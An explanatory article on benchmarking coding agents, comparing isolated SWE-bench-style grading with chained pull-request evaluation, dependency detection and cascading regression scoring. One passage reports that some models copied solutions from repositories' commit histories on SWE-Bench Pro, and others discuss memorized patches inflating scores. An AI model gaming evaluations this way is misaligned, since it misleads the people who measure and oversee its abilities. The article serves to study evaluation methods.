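# Evaluating coding agents on chains of dependent pull requests: how carried-over context changes results

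## Testing a coding agent on one pull request at a time

A coding agent is a language model that completes programming tasks by using software tools to read, edit and run code. Developers use coding agents to fix bugs, add features and update old programs to work with newer versions of the software they depend on. Researchers compare agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic pass-or-fail grading. Most coding benchmarks use isolated evaluation, in which the agent gets one task at a time and none of its work carries over to the next. Since 2025, and mostly in 2026, researchers have also built benchmarks that use chained evaluation, in which an agent makes a series of changes to one piece of software, each starting from the code it left after the previous change.

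The tasks are based on how programmers work together. A project keeps its code in a repository, a collection of files and a record of every change to them. Each saved state in that record is a commit. When users notice a bug or want a feature, they write an issue, a short post describing it. To address the issue, a developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes, usually with a description and some tests. Tests are small programs that run part of the code and check the result. If the project's maintainers accept the pull request, they merge it, which adds its changes to the repository.

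A language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that carries out the model's commands, returns the output and selects the text the model receives at each turn. This selection matters because the model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with windows of 200,000 to one million tokens, and a large repository does not fit in them. The agent therefore opens files a few at a time. Everything it has read and written, including its mistakes, takes up room in the window until the harness removes or shortens it.

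### How SWE-bench grades one fix

With *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern that most later benchmarks follow. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories on GitHub and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the developers' patch (their code change) and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

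In an invented example, a Python library has a function, `slugify`, that turns article titles into web addresses, so "Red Apples" becomes `red-apples`. A user reports in an issue that typing two spaces between the words produces `red--apples`. A developer fixes the function and adds a test for the double space, and the maintainers merge the pull request. An evaluation of a coding agent on this task runs as follows.

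1. The evaluator restores the repository to its base commit, the state just before the developer's pull request.
2. The agent receives the issue text and the codebase. It does not see the developer's patch or the new test.
3. The agent explores the repository and edits files. The harness saves the edits as a patch, a list of lines to remove and lines to add.
4. The evaluator applies the patch to the base commit and runs two groups of hidden tests, called fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass.
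5. The evaluator discards the agent's copy of the repository and its conversation. The next task starts from its own base commit, with an empty context window.

A fail-to-pass test fails before the developers' patch and passes after it, so it shows whether the agent made the requested change. Here it is the new test, which checks that the double-spaced title gives `red-apples`. A pass-to-pass test passes before and after the patch, and shows whether the agent preserved existing behaviour. The library might already have one that checks that "Draft--Two", with a deliberate double hyphen, gives `draft--two`. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) requires both groups of tests to pass for an attempt to succeed. If the agent replaces every run of hyphens with a single hyphen, the fail-to-pass test passes, but the agent gets no credit because "Draft--Two" now gives `draft-two` and the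 pass-to-pass test fails.

Real tasks are bigger than this, though often not by much. In the original dataset, the issue text averages 195 words, and the developers' patch changes about 33 lines in one or two files, in a codebase of 438,000 lines. The median task has 51 tests that check whether existing behaviour still works.

In the first tests, by Jimenez and colleagues, a search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model wrote a patch from those without exploring the code itself. Claude 2 did best, resolving 1.96% of the tasks. When the limit on its input went from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, its score fell to 1.22%, even though the larger selection contained more of the files that needed editing. The harness made a bigger difference. OpenAI noted that by 2024, GPT-4's results on an easier 300-task subset ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based harness to 28.3% with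 a later one.

### What the reset removes

The reset in step 5 takes away three things that a human programmer would still have on the next job.

Testing one pull request at a time discards the agent's earlier code. Suppose the agent had fixed the bug by replacing each pair of spaces with one space. That passes the double-space test, but three spaces in a row still produce two hyphens. The next task, cutting long addresses to a maximum length, starts from the developers' repository, where the function handles any number of spaces. The agent's weaker fix is gone, so it can't cause problems in later tasks.

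The agent also loses the earlier conversation, which is the record of its messages, its commands and their output. While fixing the first bug, it may have learned which command runs the tests and that the site's news feed also calls `slugify`. It now has to find out both again. But it also loses any wrong theories it had formed and pages of output that no longer matter, so it isn't obvious in advance whether losing the conversation hurts or helps.

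The remaining loss, which is easier to miss, is that the agent no longer has to keep its own earlier fixes working. While adding the maximum length, an agent could easily rewrite `slugify` and bring back the double hyphen. An isolated benchmark may well catch this, because the double-space test passes before and after the second pull request and so can serve as a pass-to-pass test. But the agent would then be breaking the developers' fix. It has already received credit for its own fix and can't lose that credit through later changes. In a chain, tests from earlier steps can be rerun on the agent's own code.

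Researchers can restore the agent's earlier fixes and its conversation separately. Jin and colleagues gave agents the same bugs under three conditions: with the developers' earlier fixes, with the agent's own earlier fixes and a fresh conversation, and with the agent's own earlier fixes and the old conversation. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of the conversation, since in both the agent works on code it has changed itself.

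Benchmark designers still have good reasons to reset between tasks. Every agent starts task 200 in the same state, whatever it did on task 199, so the scores are comparable. Resetting also makes failures easier to trace, because a test that fails at the fourth step of a chain may fail due to a mistake made at the first. Isolated tasks can run in parallel on many machines, but the fourth step of a chain cannot start until the third has finished. Resetting also makes the hidden tests more reliable. The designers checked those tests against the developers' code, and a repository that an agent has changed may fail them for reasons unrelated to the bug, such as a function with a different name.

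But isolated evaluation reveals very little about how easy an agent's code is to build on. A patch can pass its tests even if it rewrites files unnecessarily or leaves out supporting changes that the issue never mentioned. Jin and colleagues found cases of both in which a later fix failed. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) objects to the reset on similar grounds and reports isolated success rates up to 20 percentage points higher than those in its multi-step settings.

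### Flawed tasks and rising scores

Isolated benchmarks can also be flawed as tests of single pull requests. They reuse issues and tests that developers wrote for colleagues, who could ask what was meant. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers for each. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for issue texts that left too much unsaid, and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. These rates are probably too high, since one severe rating out of three was enough to flag a task. Still, some of the flagged tasks were plainly unfair. In one, the issue described a scikit-learn function that ignored its `copy` setting, but the hidden test required a deprecation warning whose exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see.

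OpenAI and the SWE-bench team kept 500 of the reviewed tasks and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on this set, compared with 16% on the original. Verified became the standard benchmark in announcements of new models, and by early 2026 the best score was 80.9%.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on Verified and urged other developers to do the same, explaining why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its engineers had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and judged 59.4% of them seriously flawed. Of the audited tasks, 35.5% had narrow tests, which require a detail that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one task asked for type hints in the diagrams that a Python tool draws, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name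 that isn't in the issue. Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for work that wasn't requested in the issue. In one case, the developers' pull request had fixed three bugs and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen tasks and their solutions during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task, and all three could reproduce the developers' patch or the exact issue text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the issue did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which release of the Django web framework had introduced it.

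Scores kept rising after that. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' own documents lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on Verified in June 2026. That leaves 25 failures among the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI's audit found about 82 flawed tasks, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of them, which is odd for tasks judged to be flawed. The auditors may have been too harsh, newer models may be better at guessing what a maintainer would have done, or the model may have memorized the published solutions. The score alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

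OpenAI had recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which follows the same one-task protocol. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, five months after recommending Pro, OpenAI withdrew its advice, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of the flaws raise agents' scores, because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks without saying which tasks had failed the audits.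 Without that list, people outside the company can't easily recompute scores on the sound tasks.

By late 2026, launch announcements were dropping both benchmarks. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), which presents a new coding model, compares eight models on five benchmarks, but not on Verified or Pro. Newer single-task benchmarks try to avoid the known flaws by having experts write the tasks from scratch. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) collected 100 change requests, each with its own grader, from practising engineers and checked before release that the reference solution earned full marks and the untouched repository earned none. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These scores aren't comparable to the 95% on Verified, because Pigott chose the tasks for their difficulty and the graders give partial credit.

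Improving tasks of this kind does not remove the reset between them. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, observe that most benchmarks still score one task at a time. They also warn that mismatches between instructions and tests do more damage over a long series of steps, because every step adds requirements.

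## What makes a series of pull requests a dependent chain

A pull request depends on an earlier one if it doesn't work properly without it. To test this, a researcher takes the developers' code, removes the earlier pull request and runs the later one's fail-to-pass tests. If the tests fail, or the program no longer builds, the later pull request depends on the earlier one. In a dependent chain, every pull request after the first depends on at least one before it.

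Running this experiment on every pair of changes in a long history would take a lot of computing, so benchmark designers mostly look for signs of dependence that are easier to check, such as two changes to the same file. These signs can be wrong.

### Signs of dependence and real dependence

In the invented `slugify` library, the fix for double spaces adds a small function, `collapse_spaces`, to `text.py` and changes one line of `slugify` to call it. Each of the following pull requests relates to that fix in a different way.

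- Closeness in time: the next day, the developers correct how the site prints dates. The two changes have nothing else in common.
- A shared file: a pull request adds a word counter to `text.py`. Neither piece of code calls the other, so the developers could have merged the two in either order.
- Use of earlier code: a pull request tidies authors' names by calling `collapse_spaces`. The developers' patch crashes if that function is missing. But an agent could write its own code for removing spaces, so the patch depends on the fix and the task doesn't.
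- Edits to earlier lines: a pull request renames a variable on the line of `slugify` that the fix changed. The command `git blame`, which lists the commit that last changed each line, connects the two. The program behaves exactly as before.
- Behaviour: the news feed starts to hide duplicate articles by comparing their web addresses. A test gives it "Red Apples" typed once with one space and once with two. Without the fix the addresses differ, and the test fails.

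The news feed case is the only one in which the task itself depends on the earlier fix. Its pull request edits a different file, touches none of the fix's lines, and calls `slugify`, which existed before the fix. A search for shared files, new functions or overlapping lines would miss this dependency and pick up the word counter and the renamed variable instead.

Developers sometimes record a connection between pull requests themselves. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) describes chains of up to five pull requests from nine repositories, linked by commit messages or review comments that cite an earlier pull request. These chains serve as training data, not as a benchmark. A citation is good evidence that the developers saw a connection, but the connection could be any of the kinds above.

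Dependencies also vary in strength. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a dependency strong if leaving out the earlier work makes the later work fail to build or fail its tests, and weak if the later work loses some functionality but still works at a basic level.

### How much of a chain is linked

Shastry and colleagues present SWE-STEPS as a benchmark of dependent pull request chains, but they formed the chains by date, from the usable pull requests within a chosen period. They then looked for two signs of dependence: later code that refers to a class an earlier pull request added, changed or deleted, and edits to earlier lines, found with `git blame`. They report interdependent pull requests in 48.7% of the chains, but did not filter the chains by these signs because such links were rare.

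About half of the chains have no detected link beyond sharing a repository and time period. The true share of linked chains could be higher, since the class check misses links through standalone functions, or lower, since a renamed variable counts as a link. The figure is also per chain, so it doesn't show how many of the pull requests in each chain are connected.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, looked at behaviour instead. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 chains of three changes from 50 Python repositories, so 200 changes come second or third in a chain. Two language models labelled how each of these relates to the earlier changes in its chain, and a further step settled disagreements. By these labels, 106 extend earlier behaviour, 14 modify it, 25 depend on it and 55 are independent. Only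 122 of the 200 change a file that an earlier change had touched, so at least 23 of the 145 connected changes share no file with the earlier ones, as in the news feed example above.

The share of pull requests that count as dependent can vary widely with the definition of dependence. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) built chains of 20 requests and measured dependence in nine ways. Of the requests after the first, 98.1% change a file that an earlier request changed, 72.3% refer to a function or class that an earlier request introduced, and 19.0% import a module (a reusable code file) that an earlier request created. Their main measure counts a request as dependent if it uses a function, class or module that an earlier request introduced, which is true of 73.3% of requests. By that measure, the longest run of successive dependencies has a median of six links,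 and they warn against treating 20 requests as a 20-link dependency chain.

Dependencies in BOBA-Bench also often skip over intermediate requests. A request uses something introduced by the request just before it in 29% of cases, and the twentieth request uses something from the first in 27% of chains. Many of these chains start early in a project's life, so the first requests probably create core code that later requests use. An agent's mistake in that core code could affect many more later steps than a mistake at step 12, which might affect none.

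### From a commit history to a working chain

The first step in building a chain is mining, or searching a repository's history for changes that can serve as tasks. Cuadron and Gupta go through the commits from oldest to newest and group neighbouring ones until the group changes both the program and its tests. If a group fails the checks described below, they merge it into the next one. The requests therefore vary a lot in size, with a median of three commits and a maximum of 163. Pan and colleagues instead pick single commits that each have one purpose, and skip the rest. For 139 of the 200 later changes, they skipped between 1 and 316 preceding commits, so many of their chains run on versions of the code that never existed in the project.

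To stop agents from copying solutions out of the commit history, as some models did on SWE-Bench Pro, Shastry and colleagues cut the history off at the chain's starting commit.

Vague task instructions cause trouble in isolated tasks, and a chain adds the risk that a test at the fourth step may call a function by the name the developers gave it at the first. Shastry and colleagues give the agent the names and signatures of the functions and classes in the developers' patch. Pan and colleagues, whose instructions have a median length of 24 words, check that later instructions don't rely on details of the developers' earlier patches.

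Language models often write the text of the requests. For BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta had Claude Opus 4.8 write each request from the tests, commit messages and linked issues, without seeing the developers' patch. Models from three families then compared the text with the tests until all three accepted the same wording. When two models attempted each request starting from the developers' code, they solved 78% between them. The rest may be hard, or their text may still leave something out. For SWE-Milestone, a model drafted the text from the developers' patches, and human reviewers revised it for 71% of the tasks. The most common revision was to remove details that gave away the developers' solution.

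The designers then check every task separately, as SWE-bench's designers did, by running the tests before and after applying the developers' patch. Cuadron and Gupta run the tests three times before the patch and three times after it to remove tests that pass or fail at random. Pan and colleagues found that for 108 of their 300 changes, none of the developers' tests distinguished a correct solution from the old code, so they wrote new tests from the instruction.

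Tasks that pass separately may still clash in a sequence, so the last check is a replay. In SWE-Maintain, the code starts in state S0. Applying the developers' patches P1, P2 and P3 in order produces S1, S2 and S3. If T1, T2 and T3 are the tests for the three changes, then:

- S1 must pass T1.
- S2 must pass T1 and T2.
- S3 must pass T1, T2 and T3.

Pan and colleagues remove superseded tests, which affects the final steps of six chains. If an agent's code later fails one of the remaining tests, the sequence itself can't be the cause, because the developers' patches passed those tests.

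A successful replay shows that the changes are compatible, but not that they depend on each other. The double-space fix and the date correction would pass a replay in either order. To detect dependence, the designers would have to leave out a patch and see what breaks.

### An overlap filter and a dependency graph

ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone find linked changes in different ways. Jin and colleagues took bug-fixing tasks from six existing datasets and sorted each repository's tasks by date. They joined two tasks if no commits came between them, or if the later patch and its tests applied cleanly to the code left by the earlier fix. They then listed the files, functions and classes each patch changed, discarded groups with no overlap, and replayed the developers' patches for the remaining groups.

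This method requires few resources, and every remaining chain has passed an execution check. But changes can pass the filter just by sharing a file, so a chain could consist of changes like the word counter and the double-space fix. The filter would also reject changes that interact only through behaviour.

Deng and colleagues build a dependency graph, in which arrows run from each piece of work to the work that needs it and never form a loop. They use `git blame` to connect individual commits made between two releases. A language model then picks commits that start a distinct line of development, and other model instances group related commits around them into milestones, each with a coherent goal. Most arrows between milestones come from `git blame`. A model also examines the code and proposes arrows for dependencies that don't involve shared lines, such as one function calling another.

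The pipeline then rebuilds the code by applying the commits in an order the graph allows, which can differ from the developers' original order. If a commit no longer applies, a model usually adds the missing dependency to the graph. This is closer to the leave-one-out experiment than a replay in the original order would be, because reordering commits can expose a hidden dependency.

The result is seven graphs with 98 milestones and 109 dependencies. An agent receives a milestone only after submitting all the milestones it depends on, and unrelated milestones can be completed in any order. The graphs aren't single chains. For example, the one for Element Web, a chat application, has 18 milestones and 12 dependencies, so it has at least six unconnected parts.

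How the graph is drawn also affects what counts as dependent. Deng and colleagues compared the graph their pipeline generated for one release of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, with one that a person made from the release notes. Eight of the 14 dependencies in the pipeline's graph were strong, compared with two of 19 in the person's. The groupings agreed only moderately, scoring 0.538 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. The person put bug fixes from across the release into one "stability" milestone, while the pipeline spread them over eight. The pipeline also dropped 172 of the 373 commits, including 39% of the small independent bug fixes. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering may favour heavily connected work over ordinary maintenance.

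### Following one feature

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to build dependence into the tasks in *FEATUREARC*. They had earlier split single feature requests into stages, but the stages behaved mostly like separate tasks. They then searched repository histories for features that developers had extended several times. In one example, the first stage adds a command that starts a run, the second adds a command that calls the first and waits for the result, and the third lets the feature accept files.

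Their pipeline finds such sequences by connecting commits that share code, file history, references or imports. A model reviews each candidate and keeps it only if every stage extends the same feature in a way that users can see and tests can check. The pipeline then removes the whole feature from a late version of the repository, leaving unrelated later changes in place, and adds the developers' patches back one stage at a time. On average, a later stage shares 54.3% of its changed files with earlier stages.

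If the stages depend on each other, failing an early stage should make later stages harder, and the results fit this. Across ten agents, the fail-to-pass tests succeeded in 70.2% of stages that followed a passed stage and 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. Part of this gap is probably due to some features being harder than others, since an agent that struggles with one stage may struggle with the next for the same reason. Agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% and 49.3%. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, Wang and colleagues found no sign that the agent had noticed its earlier error.

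### How large a step should be

Two benchmarks from 2025 were forerunners of these chains. SWE-Bench-CL ordered tasks from SWE-bench Verified by date to study whether agents learn from earlier tasks, so consecutive tasks are close in time but don't necessarily depend on each other. SWE-EVO used larger tasks. Deng and colleagues report that each one bundles all the changes between two releases, and that the code resets before the next task. SWE-Chain (2026), by contrast, links releases together. Cuadron and Gupta list it as having 12 chains from nine repositories, with an average of 12.9 steps.

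Deng and colleagues argue that a release is too coarse a step because it merges hundreds of connected commits into one update. They consider single commits too uneven, since one may correct a typo and another may redesign a component. Milestones are meant to fall between the two. They estimate that a milestone would take a human developer one to three days in six of their seven repositories, and four hours to a day in the seventh.

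The labels don't reliably indicate size, though. Deng and colleagues report that the developers' patch for a SWE-EVO release averages 611 lines, only slightly more than the 570 for a milestone. Small steps with one purpose each, like the changes in SWE-Maintain (a median of 17 changed lines), also make it easier to trace a failure to its cause.

| Benchmark | Step | Steps per chain | Chains and repositories | Languages | Does the agent's code carry over? | Does the conversation carry over? | Do earlier tests stay in force? |
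|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainSWE, Jin and colleagues | Bug fix | 3 to 5 | 100 chains, 54 repositories | Python | Yes, in two of three conditions | Yes, in one condition | Only if they are on the current fix's own test list |
| SWE-STEPS, Shastry and colleagues | Pull request | 3 to 11 | 168 chains, 6 repositories | Python | Yes, in the conversational setting | Yes, in the conversational setting | Yes |
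| BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta | Request (median 73 changed lines) | 20 | 280 chains, 140 repositories | Python | Yes | No, in the main test | Yes |
| FeatureArc, Wang and colleagues | Extension of a feature (median 426 changed lines) | 2 to 10 | 73 chains, 53 repositories | Python, TypeScript, Rust, Go | Yes | Yes | A final check covers the whole feature |
| SWE-Milestone, Deng and colleagues | Milestone (average 570 lines) | 9 to 23 | 7 graphs, 7 repositories | Go, Rust, Java, TypeScript, Python | Yes | Yes, shortened when it gets too long | Yes |
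| SWE-EVO, as Deng and colleagues describe it | Release (average 611 lines) | 1 | 48 tasks, 7 repositories | Python | No | No | No |

An agent's code doesn't necessarily carry over from one task in a chain to the next. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups commits into milestones and orders them by date, but it builds the chains from successive states of the reference code. The agent apparently starts each milestone from the developers' code, so its own earlier mistakes would be gone. This design suits the paper's question of whether an agent's memory keeps up with a changing repository.

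### Small samples and memorized code

Long chains are hard to find. Cuadron and Gupta began with 25,519 requests that had passed their tests, from 1,491 repositories. After they required unbroken runs of 20 and made further checks, 4,404 requests from 140 repositories remained. Some chains overlap, so 1,196 of the 5,600 steps in BOBA-Bench repeat a request from another chain. Jin and colleagues drew on datasets that rarely include consecutive tasks, and 97 of their 100 chains have exactly three steps. They also kept only chains in which the model Qwen3.7-Max could fix more than half of the bugs when it started each fix from the developers' code. This removes chains that are too hard, but the rest are not a random sample of maintenance work.

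With few chains, chance has a large effect on the scores. Cuadron and Gupta calculate a 95% margin of error of about 30 percentage points for a success rate measured on seven chains, compared with about 6 points for 280. The seven-chain figure somewhat overstates the error for SWE-Milestone, which grades 98 milestones separately, but milestones in one repository share code and earlier mistakes, so they don't count as 98 independent trials. Because of cost, Shastry and colleagues ran their strongest models on only 15 of the 168 chains they built, a total of 80 pull requests.

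Contamination is also a risk, since all of these chains come from public repositories. Jin and colleagues found that agents starting from the developers' earlier fixes solved 65.9% of bugs reported more than four years before the model's release and 46.7% of those reported in the final year before release. Memorization could explain this difference, but so could older bugs being easier.

Cuadron and Gupta tested for memorization directly. Three Claude models reproduced 14% to 19% of sampled code changes almost word for word. They did not complete measurably more chains from the repositories they had memorized, but the margins of error were 12 to 18 points, so a real advantage could have gone undetected.

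Memorization could also distort comparisons between isolated and chained tasks. An isolated task starts from the developers' code, so a remembered patch fits. In a chain, the agent builds on its own earlier changes, which may have named or arranged things differently, and the same patch may no longer fit. Some of the drop in scores from isolated to chained tasks could therefore come from memorized patches becoming less useful.

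## Cascading regression tests: checking a new change against earlier fixes

When developers merge a bug fix, its test stays in the repository and runs again on every later pull request. If a later change brings the bug back (a regression), the test fails and the developers can correct the change before merging it. Most benchmarks with chained evaluation copy this practice by rerunning the tests from earlier steps at later ones.

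The word "cascading" comes from SWE-STEPS. Shastry and colleagues write that tests cascade along a chain because later pull requests must still meet obligations from earlier ones. The conference version of the paper gives the reason as "changes persist, tests accumulate". In the paper's conversational setting, when the agent finishes the third pull request, the evaluator runs the tests for the third, the second and the first.

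*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to programs that agents write from scratch and then extend. It has 36 hand-written problems divided into 196 checkpoints, each with a new specification. At each checkpoint, the tests from all earlier checkpoints serve as regression tests.

### The rule and its exceptions

Let Tk be the set of tests for step k, both fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass. Let Wk be the set of tests that the benchmark's designers have withdrawn by that step. After step k, the agent's repository must pass every test in

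(T1 ∪ T2 ∪ … ∪ Tk) − Wk

The symbol ∪ joins sets, so the set contains every test from the first k steps except the withdrawn ones. It usually grows along the chain, so a late step can be harder to pass than an early one even if the requested changes are equally difficult.

The designers withdraw a test when it is superseded, meaning that a later developer change deliberately altered the behaviour it checks. Developers also break things by accident, so if the designers withdrew every test that the developers' later code fails, agents could repeat those accidents without being caught. Cuadron and Gupta avoid withdrawals by releasing a chain only if the developers' patches pass every hidden test at every state.

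Pan and colleagues replayed the developers' patches, so when an earlier test fails, they can attribute the failure to the agent's code. But the replay doesn't identify the step that caused the failure or show that the agent could have known what the test would check.

The fail-to-pass tests from step 1 serve as pass-to-pass tests at step 2, but the agent's code may never have passed them. A failure of an earlier test can therefore be one of two things:

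- An inherited failure is a test from an earlier step that already fails when the agent begins the current step.
- A new regression is a test that passed when the current step began and fails when it ends.

The two look identical in a test run at the end of the step, so the evaluator also needs the results from before the step to tell them apart.

### One chain scored four ways

Suppose an agent works through three pull requests in the invented `slugify` library, building each one on the code it left after the previous one. The agent doesn't see the tests.

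1. Extra spaces in a title should no longer produce extra hyphens. The agent replaces each pair of spaces with one space, which handles two spaces but not three.
2. Addresses may have at most 20 characters. The agent rewrites the function and loses the code that dealt with extra spaces. The new version turns every space into a hyphen and cuts the result at 20 characters.
3. The cut should fall between words. The agent splits the title into words and joins as many as fit. Splitting ignores extra spaces, so the change happens to repair the earlier faults too.

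The chain has ten tests.

| Test | What it checks | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `double_space` | "Red Apples" with two spaces gives `red-apples` | Pass | Fail (new regression) | Pass (repaired) |
| `triple_space` | "Red Apples" with three spaces gives `red-apples` | Fail | Fail (inherited) | Pass (repaired) |
| `edge_spaces` | Spaces before and after the title disappear | Pass | Fail (new regression) | Pass (repaired) |
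| `keep_hyphens` | "Draft--Two" gives `draft--two` | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `max_length` | A long title gives at most 20 characters | Not yet in force | Pass | Pass |
| `exact_cut` | "Strawberry Jam Recipes" gives `strawberry-jam-recip` | Not yet in force | Pass | Withdrawn |
| `short_title` | "Jam" gives `jam` | Not yet in force | Pass | Pass |
| `whole_words` | "Strawberry Jam Recipes" gives `strawberry-jam` | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | Pass |
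| `exact_fit` | "Strawberry Jam Sales", exactly 20 characters, stays whole | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | Pass |
| `long_word` | A single word of 25 letters gives its first 20 | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | Pass |

No program can pass both `exact_cut` and `whole_words`, because they require different addresses for the same title. The developers changed their minds about the cut, so `exact_cut` no longer applies from step 3 onward.

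An evaluator could score this chain in at least four ways.

| What the evaluator counts | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current step's tests only | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| All accumulated tests | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| New regressions only | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Final state only | No verdict | No verdict | Pass |

If only the current step's tests count, the agent completes steps 2 and 3, and the damage at step 2 goes unnoticed. If all accumulated tests count, it completes only step 3. If only new regressions count, the agent isn't penalised at step 1, even though it didn't finish the fix, because it broke nothing that had worked before. The fourth method scores only the final state, which is perfect, so the agent gets full marks even though it failed the first request and broke two working behaviours at the second.

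If the designers had forgotten to withdraw `exact_cut`, the second, third and fourth methods would all fail step 3, and so would the developers' own code.

Researchers use all four methods, sometimes more than one in the same study. Pan and colleagues report one rate for the current tests (Task Resolution) and another for the current and earlier tests together (Event Resolve). Cuadron and Gupta base their main score on the final state. They also report how often a new regression appears in a chain, whether or not the agent later repairs it, and a stricter score that counts only chains in which every request passed at its own step and nothing ever broke. Agents finished 51% of chains on average by the main score and 39% by the strict one, so repairs like the one at step 3 explain a noticeable share of the successes.

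### Charging one mistake once or many times

Even if the agent had added the length limit correctly at step 2 without breaking anything, the step would still fail when scored on all accumulated tests, because three spaces would still produce two hyphens. One mistake would be counted twice. In a chain of 20 steps, the same mistake would make all 20 fail if the agent made it at the first step and never repaired it, but only one if the agent made it at the last step.

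There is a reasonable case for counting the same fault again at each later step. Someone who takes over the repository after step 2 gets a function that mishandles spaces, and it makes no difference to them when the fault arose. Pan and colleagues defend Event Resolve because it measures what a maintainer cares about, which is whether the request is done and nothing from earlier is broken. They also acknowledge that part of the loss they measure with it follows from how the metric is defined.

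But repeated charges make the step scores hard to interpret. A low score could mean that the agent made many mistakes or that it made one early mistake and then worked well. Orlanski and colleagues warn that a mistake at the second checkpoint "can zero out later checkpoints even if later code partly works", so they score the same runs in three ways. For GPT-5.5, which had the best strict score of their 15 models, the results were:

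- 14.8% of checkpoints passed every test, including all those from earlier checkpoints.
- 28.1% passed every test that belonged to the checkpoint itself.
- 66.8% passed the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows.

The first two figures differ by about 26 of the 196 checkpoints, where GPT-5.5 met all of the new requirements and failed only older tests. The scores don't separate inherited failures from new regressions. The larger drop, from 66.8% to 28.1%, comes from error handling and less obvious cases covered by the checkpoint's own hidden tests, not from the cascading tests.

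Counting only new regressions avoids penalizing an agent repeatedly for the same regression, but it rewards caution too much, since an agent that changes nothing causes no regressions. Results from Shastry and colleagues show that a model can be good at preserving existing behavior but poor at making the requested changes. When agents received all the requests in a chain at once, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini passed 95.1% of the pass-to-pass tests, the highest rate of the five models, but only 29.4% of the fail-to-pass tests, the lowest rate.

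Benchmarks define "regression" differently. Cuadron and Gupta count any test that passed before a request and fails after it. By that definition, 23% to 43% of attempts at a 20-request chain contain a regression, depending on the model, and the broken test usually comes from one of the agent's own earlier requests. Wang and colleagues look for regressions only in runs where every stage passed its own fail-to-pass tests, and find them uncommon. The two findings are compatible because Wang and colleagues use shorter chains, and excluding runs with a failed stage probably selects easier features and more careful work.

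### How SWE-Chain sorts its tests

*SWE-Chain* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares each test's result before and after a step to avoid penalizing an agent repeatedly for the same failure. Each step upgrades a Python package from one published release to the next. One chain takes the web framework Flask from version 2.0.0 to 2.3.3 in 17 upgrades. The 12 chains contain 155 upgrades and 1,660 separate requirements, which GPT-5.4 wrote by matching each entry in the release notes to the code that the developers had changed. For each upgrade, the agent starts a new session on the code it produced for the previous release, with the package's own tests removed.

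The evaluator then runs the new release's full test suite on the agent's code from before and after the upgrade. This suite contains few superseded tests, because the developers deleted or rewrote outdated tests before publishing the release.

Lam and colleagues call a test upgrade-related if it fails or crashes on the developers' old release but passes on their new one, which makes it a fail-to-pass test for the upgrade. They then sort every test into one of six categories.

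| Category | Upgrade-related? | Agent's code before the upgrade | Agent's code after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Yes | Either result | Pass |
| Unresolved | Yes | Either result | Fail |
| Preserved | No | Pass | Pass |
| Regressed | No | Pass | Fail |
| Recovered | No | Fail | Pass |
| Unrecovered | No | Fail | Fail |

The scores for a chain use three of these categories, with the counts added up over all its upgrades:

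- Resolving = resolved ÷ (resolved + unresolved)
- Precision = resolved ÷ (resolved + regressed)
- F1 = 2 × resolved ÷ (2 × resolved + regressed + unresolved)

Resolving is the share of the new behaviour that the agent delivered. Precision falls as the agent breaks more of what worked before. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

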